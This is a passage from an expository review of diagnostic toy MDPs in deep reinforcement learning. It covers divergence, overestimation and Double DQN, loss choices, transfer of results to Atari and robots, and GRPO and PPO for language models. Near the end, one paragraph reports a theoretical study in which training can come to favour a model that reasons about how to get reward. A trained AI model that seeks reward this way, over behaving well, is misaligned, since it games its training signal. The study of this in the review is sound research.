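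The absence of overflow is weaker evidence than it seems, because the study used the Adam optimizer with a stepsize of 0.0001. Adam moves each weight by roughly the stepsize per update, however large the error, so a weight could move by at most about 120 over the roughly 1.2 million updates in a run. With four layers of weights, the estimates can grow roughly with the fourth power of the number of updates. That is fast enough to make them absurdly large, but much slower than the exponential growth in Baird's problem.

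Runs whose value estimates grew far too large generally scored lower. That fits the third claim but doesn't prove it, because one-step targets may also lower scores by passing rewards back slowly. Some Q-learning runs had estimates around 1,000 and still played reasonably well, probably because the estimates still kept the actions in the same order. The best single setting across all games even used plain Q-learning targets, with ten reward steps, a large network and uniform replay.

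The reported frequency of divergence also depends on how it is defined. In *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019) call divergence the most common failure of deep Q-learning and say such failures are frequent in practice. They use the term for unrealistically high values that ruin the policy, whereas Fu and colleagues' rate of 0.9% counts only estimates above ten times the largest optimal value. The 61% on Atari is not a general rate either, because six of the seven replay schemes used prioritization, some of it very strong.

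Simple analysis can still suggest how to fix an algorithm. Achiam and colleagues used a linear approximation of a network's update to work out when the update is certain to bring estimates closer together. They used this result to design an algorithm that learned stably on simulated robots without target networks or adaptive optimizers, with scores near or above the best at the time.

### Overestimation and Double DQN

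In Sutton and Barto's Example 6.7, random rewards cause the overestimation. The Atari games that van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, used were deterministic, so that cause was missing. They proved that errors of any origin can have the same effect. Suppose $m$ actions are equally good, and the errors in their estimates add up to zero and have a mean square of $C$. The largest estimate is then too high by at least

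$$\sqrt{\frac{C}{m-1}}$$

With ten actions and $C = 1$, the minimum overestimate is ⅓, which occurs when nine estimates are too high by ⅓ and the tenth is too low by 3. A network that fits its targets imperfectly can produce such errors even without noise.

In all 49 Atari games tested, DQN's value estimates were higher than the discounted rewards that the trained agents actually collected, though by very different amounts. In Pong the error was slight, and the agent still played optimally.

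They then tested the repair by changing only the target and keeping the settings that had worked for DQN. Scores are on a scale where random play is 0% and a human tester is 100%:

| Evaluation | Median, DQN | Median, Double DQN | Mean, DQN | Mean, Double DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual start, 5 minutes of play | 93.5% | 114.7% | 241.1% | 330.3% |
| Start from a human's game, up to 30 minutes | 47.5% | 88.4% | 122.0% | 273.1% |

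In the first evaluation, Double DQN scored higher than DQN on 30 games, lower on 18, and the same on Montezuma's Revenge. The score on Road Runner rose from 233% with DQN to 617% with Double DQN, while the score on Centipede fell from 63% to 21%. On Asterix and Wizard of Wor, DQN's scores dropped just as its estimates began to rise sharply. Double DQN learned much more stably on both games with the same network and the same kind of data, which is evidence against blaming the deadly triad for the drops. These results are about the closest in the literature to establishing all three claims for one fault.

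The repair was far from complete. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, found that Double DQN still overestimated in 56 of 57 games. Its second opinion comes from an older copy of the same network, which tends to make the same mistakes. They instead trained two sets of value estimates, each using the other to evaluate its chosen actions, as in the original Double Q-learning. Three versions differed in how much of the network the two sets shared:

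| Shared part of the network | Overestimation | Typical score compared with Double DQN |
|---|---|---|
| All hidden layers | Lower in 42 of 57 games | 31% higher |
| Only the layers that process the image | Lower still, often negative | 32% higher |
| Nothing | Lowest, often negative | 23% higher |

The scores are interquartile means over all games, from five runs each. The last version overestimated least but did not score highest, so less overestimation does not always mean better play. In a test on 11 games, Nagarajan and colleagues also gave each set of estimates its own replay buffer. This reduced overestimation further, but scores fell slightly when the sets shared hidden layers and substantially when they shared nothing.

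Their method also makes half as many network updates as Double DQN, which might by itself explain the gain. To check, they halved Double DQN's updates, and its scores did not improve. When they doubled the new method's updates, it still overestimated less than Double DQN but scored worse than before. Overestimation is thus common on Atari, and reducing it has often helped, but a larger reduction does not reliably bring a larger gain in score.

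### Squared errors, clipping and classification

Cliff World was designed so that squared errors would perform badly, but they have done fairly well on most other problems. *Revisiting Rainbow* (Obando-Ceron and Castro, 2020) compared DQN trained with a squared error and with the usual Huber loss on four small control problems and the five simplified Atari games in MinAtar. With the Adam optimizer, the squared error did much better on all nine.

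They then tried both on 60 full Atari games, with five runs per game. The squared error with Adam did far better than the Huber function with RMSProp, the combination in the original DQN. With RMSProp, however, the Huber function tended to do better than the squared error. The result from the small problems therefore held on Atari with only one of the optimizers. Both optimizers divide each step by the recent size of the gradients, so this rescaling alone doesn't explain the difference. The squared error with Adam has since become common, and Nagarajan and colleagues used it for both Double DQN and their own method.

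These results provide little evidence about large penalties. Atari experiments usually clip rewards to between −1 and 1. The same clipping in Cliff World would reduce the penalty of 1,000 to 1, the same as for an ordinary step, and remove the difficulty the grid was meant to create. Lunar Lander is a closer test, since a crash there loses 100 points, and the squared error performed best there too. But a good landing earns 100 to 140 points, so the crash penalty isn't far larger than the other rewards, and the networks had 512 units per layer instead of Cliff World's 32.

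The MinAtar results of Patterson, Liao and White have the same limitation. They compared their three main algorithms with 30 runs per game, and each algorithm had to use one setting for all five games. On a common scale, QRC-Huber averaged 0.53, QRC 0.47 and DQN only 0.36. The 95% interval was widest for DQN, at 0.06 either side of the average, compared with 0.03 for QRC-Huber and 0.02 for QRC.

QRC-Huber's lead over QRC is statistically significant, but Patterson, Liao and White point out that no reward in MinAtar exceeds 1. If the threshold was 1, as on Cliff World, clipping could not have changed anything at the start of training, when all estimates are close to zero and no TD error can be much larger than 1. It could matter only later, when the agent expects several rewards and its estimates are off by more than 1. That effect is useful, but it differs from protecting a network against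 a rare disaster.

DQN's low score isn't evidence against clipping. Unlike QRC, DQN clips its errors, but it also lacks QRC's correction, and a few failed runs lowered its score. DQN was also tuned over four times as many settings as QRC, including different refresh intervals for its target network.

A direct test would compare QRC with QRC-Huber on large games with unclipped rewards, recording errors as well as scores. If QRC-Huber's lead grew with the size of the rarest rewards, that would be some evidence that the mechanism proposed for Cliff World also operates in larger systems. Otherwise, the fault would probably matter only on problems designed to expose it.

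Another alternative to squared errors has done well in large networks. Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues (2024), in *Stop Regressing*, turned value learning into classification. Instead of one number, the network produces a probability $\hat p_i$ for each of $m$ fixed values $z_i$, and the estimate is their average, $\sum_i \hat p_i z_i$. Their best method, HL-Gauss, spreads each target over about six neighboring values in a bell shape and then minimizes the cross-entropy

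$$-\sum_i p_i \ln \hat p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the target probability. The gradient for each output, before the step that turns outputs into probabilities, is $\hat p_i - p_i$. This always lies between −1 and 1, whereas the gradient of a squared error grows with the distance from the target.

Farebrother and colleagues report scores 30% higher on single Atari games with mixture-of-experts networks, and 1.8 to 2.1 times as high for networks that learned many Atari games at once. They also report gains of 67% in robotic manipulation and 40% for a language model playing Wordle. They attribute most of the improvement to better handling of noisy and changing targets. Cliff World has no noise, so these results don't confirm the explanation given for the Cliff World results, although both sets of results favor alternatives to squared errors.

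Cliff World would test whether this method can distinguish actions with similar values. With 51 values evenly spaced from −1,006 to 0, neighboring values are about 20 points apart. If two actions differ by one point, their predictions should differ only by a shift of about 5% of the probability from one value to the next. The classification loss would limit the influence of a fall, but the network might still confuse the actions that decide whether the agent reaches the goal.

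### Repeating small experiments in large environments

Fu and colleagues checked whether results from their small problems also held on simulated robots. Large networks again did best, and divergence remained rare. Their weighting method, AFM, clearly improved the algorithm TD3 on three robots but improved SAC only slightly. Prioritized replay had been about as good as AFM on the small problems, so those results gave no reason to prefer AFM. On the robots, however, prioritized replay did not work very well.

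Rajan and colleagues had more success with the length of a time step. In their simple task of moving an object to a target, performance depended strongly on this setting and peaked at an intermediate value. They then tuned it in more complex environments, including the simulated runner HalfCheetah, where most researchers leave it at the default. This doubled the score in some cases, though the setting mattered less on two simpler robot tasks. They learned from the small problem which setting to tune, but they had to find the right value again in each environment.

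Obando-Ceron and Castro asked whether the designers of Rainbow, which adds six components to DQN, would have reached the same conclusions without Atari. On nine small environments, as on Atari, the full combination was the best choice overall. But the results differed from those on Atari for one component, which learns the whole distribution of returns instead of the average. Adding only this component to DQN sometimes lowered the score, for example on Acrobot and the MinAtar version of Freeway. Small problems can therefore reproduce the overall result from a larger benchmark without reproducing the result for each component.

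Learned update rules are a harder test, because the rule has to work in environments unlike those it was trained on. The rule that Jackson and colleagues trained on small grids performed much worse on Atari than the best hand-designed algorithms. In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (Nature, 2025), Oh and colleagues instead used a network to discover a rule from the experience of many agents on the Atari games themselves. Their rule beat existing algorithms on Atari and also did well on benchmarks not used to discover it, while a rule discovered on simple grid worlds was much weaker.

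Small problems are better suited to diagnosis than to being the only training material in a search for an update rule. A diagnostic MDP needs to expose only one weakness, but the search needs environments that expose every kind, including those nobody has thought of.

### What small problems leave out

The designer chooses the features in Baird's problem, but a deep network learns its features while it learns the values, which creates additional problems. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning from Pixels* traces one of them to the combination of TD learning, small rewards and a convolutional encoder, the part of a network that turns an image into features. Training becomes unstable and settles early on a useless solution. A-LIX, a method that regularizes the encoder's gradients, prevented this and improved results on robot control and Atari. Cliff World couldn't have revealed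 the problem because it has no images and its rewards are too large.

Small problems also test partial observation only in limited ways. Their memory tests usually require an agent to remember one signal for a number of steps. Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, put agents with recurrent networks into ForageWorld, where they must explore, remember where food grows and survive in arenas that change from run to run. The agents developed a form of planning and a memory for several properties of each food patch. The researchers could detect these abilities only with methods borrowed from neuroscience, so a short memory test or the agents' scores would not have revealed them.

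Cliff World has four actions, while a language model has tens of thousands of tokens to choose from at every step. Having more actions increases overestimation surprisingly little. If all actions are equally good and their estimates have unit noise, the largest of 50,000 estimates is too high by about 4.2 on average, compared with 1.54 for ten. The effect on exploration is much larger, because trying 50,000 actions once each in a single state would take 50,000 visits.

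Finally, almost all diagnostic MDPs start from a network with random weights or a table of zeros. A pretrained network starts with useful features and strong preferences among actions. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* concerns language models in this position and describes, among other effects, "rich-get-richer" dynamics. A small calculation shows how such an effect can arise. Suppose a policy chooses behavior $i$ with probability $\pi_i$, computed from adjustable preferences by a softmax rule. Ordinary policy-gradient learning changes each preference, on average, by

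$$\alpha\,\pi_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

where $r_i$ is the behavior's reward and $\bar r$ is the current average. Let two behaviors earn 1 and a third earn 0, with starting probabilities of 9%, 1% and 90%. The average reward is 0.1, so the first preference grows by $0.081\alpha$ and the second by only $0.009\alpha$. Both behaviors are equally good, but the more common one pulls ahead. Which one the trained model ends up using depends on the pretrained model as well as on the rewards.

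### Language models trained without a value function

Many language models now learn to reason by reinforcement learning without any value estimates. DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2025, learned with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers, and each answer $i$ receives a reward $r_i$, for instance 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. The algorithm then computes

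$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

within the group. It makes the tokens of answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those of answers with a negative $A_i$ less likely.

GRPO doesn't bootstrap, so it can't diverge as value learners do in Baird's problem, where value estimates are updated toward one another. It also doesn't take a maximum over noisy estimates or minimize a Bellman error, which could have its minimum at the wrong value function. Most of the faults that diagnostic MDPs for value learners are designed to provoke therefore can't occur in GRPO.

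The exploration problem remains. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and writes 16 answers per prompt, all 16 fail 98.4% of the time. Every $A_i$ is then zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. The combination lock presents the same difficulty, but a language model's pretraining may have made the right sequence far more likely than chance.

Large penalties can also cause trouble in a new way. Suppose the rewards in a group of 16 answers are 0 or −1 in roughly equal numbers. Their standard deviation is about 0.5, so a difference of one point between two answers becomes a difference of 2 in $A_i$. If one of the 16 answers receives −1,000 instead, the standard deviation rises to about 242, and the same one-point difference shrinks to 0.004, which leaves almost no distinction among the other answers. This can't happen with rewards of 0 and 1, but a designer who adds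 a heavy penalty for rare bad behavior should check for it. A single prompt with two or three possible answers would be enough for the test.

Other language models still use value learners. PPO usually trains a value network alongside the policy. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025), Yuan and colleagues traced PPO's failures on long reasoning tasks to two faults in how it used that network: the network's initial estimates were biased, and the final reward shrank as it was passed back to the early tokens. With a weight of 0.95 per token, a reward 100 tokens later counts for only 0.6% of its full value unless accurate value estimates pass it on. They improved the results by training the value network in advance and changing the weighting. Farebrother and colleagues' Wordle-playing language model also learned values, and the choice of loss made a considerable difference to its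 results. A small chain with a reward at the end is still a reasonable first test for such systems.

Researchers have also begun to build toy models of faults unrelated to value estimates. *Physics of RL* examines when training favors a model that reasons about how to get reward over one that behaves well without thinking about reward. In its mathematical model, reward-seeking can start out very unlikely and still dominate after training if the training tasks are diverse enough. The diversity required roughly follows a power law in the initial probability of reward-seeking. Like Baird's problem, this result shows what can happen under stated assumptions, but not whether it happens in real training runs.

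### The dispute over toy problems

Supporters of small problems first point out that larger ones take much more computing time and money. Obando-Ceron and Castro estimate that one run on an Atari game takes about five days on a specialized processor, so five runs on each of 57 games take 34,200 hours, without any tuning. One such processor cost about as much as 20 monthly minimum wages in South America. The slowest run on their small control problems took less than two hours on an ordinary processor. When ten runs per problem gave inconclusive results, they increased the number to 100, which hardly anyone has the computing power to do on Atari.

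They also argue that leaderboards explain little, because a higher score on 57 games doesn't show which part of the algorithm produced it, and the ranking may change under other conditions. *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms* (2026) reports that algorithms that perform best when data are scarce don't necessarily perform best when data are plentiful, and that standard benchmark practice led a line of research to incorrect conclusions. However, these findings came from large-scale experiments, so they support better large experiments as much as small ones.

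Critics worry that designers can search through many small problems until one makes an algorithm fail, filling the literature with faults that rarely matter. Van Hasselt and colleagues describe the known examples of divergence with linear features as typically contrived, which is partly why they used Atari games. Cliff World is open to the same criticism because nobody has yet shown that squared errors do the same damage in a large system.

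The Atari study offers a rough check on how serious this is. Van Hasselt and colleagues tested five predictions about what makes runaway values more or less likely, drawn largely from small examples and from theory about tables and linear features. Four held up. Target networks, less overestimation and longer sequences of rewards all made runaway values less likely, and stronger prioritization made them more likely, so the contrived examples had identified real causes. The prediction about network size failed because reasoning from tables did not show how a network that learns its own features would behave.
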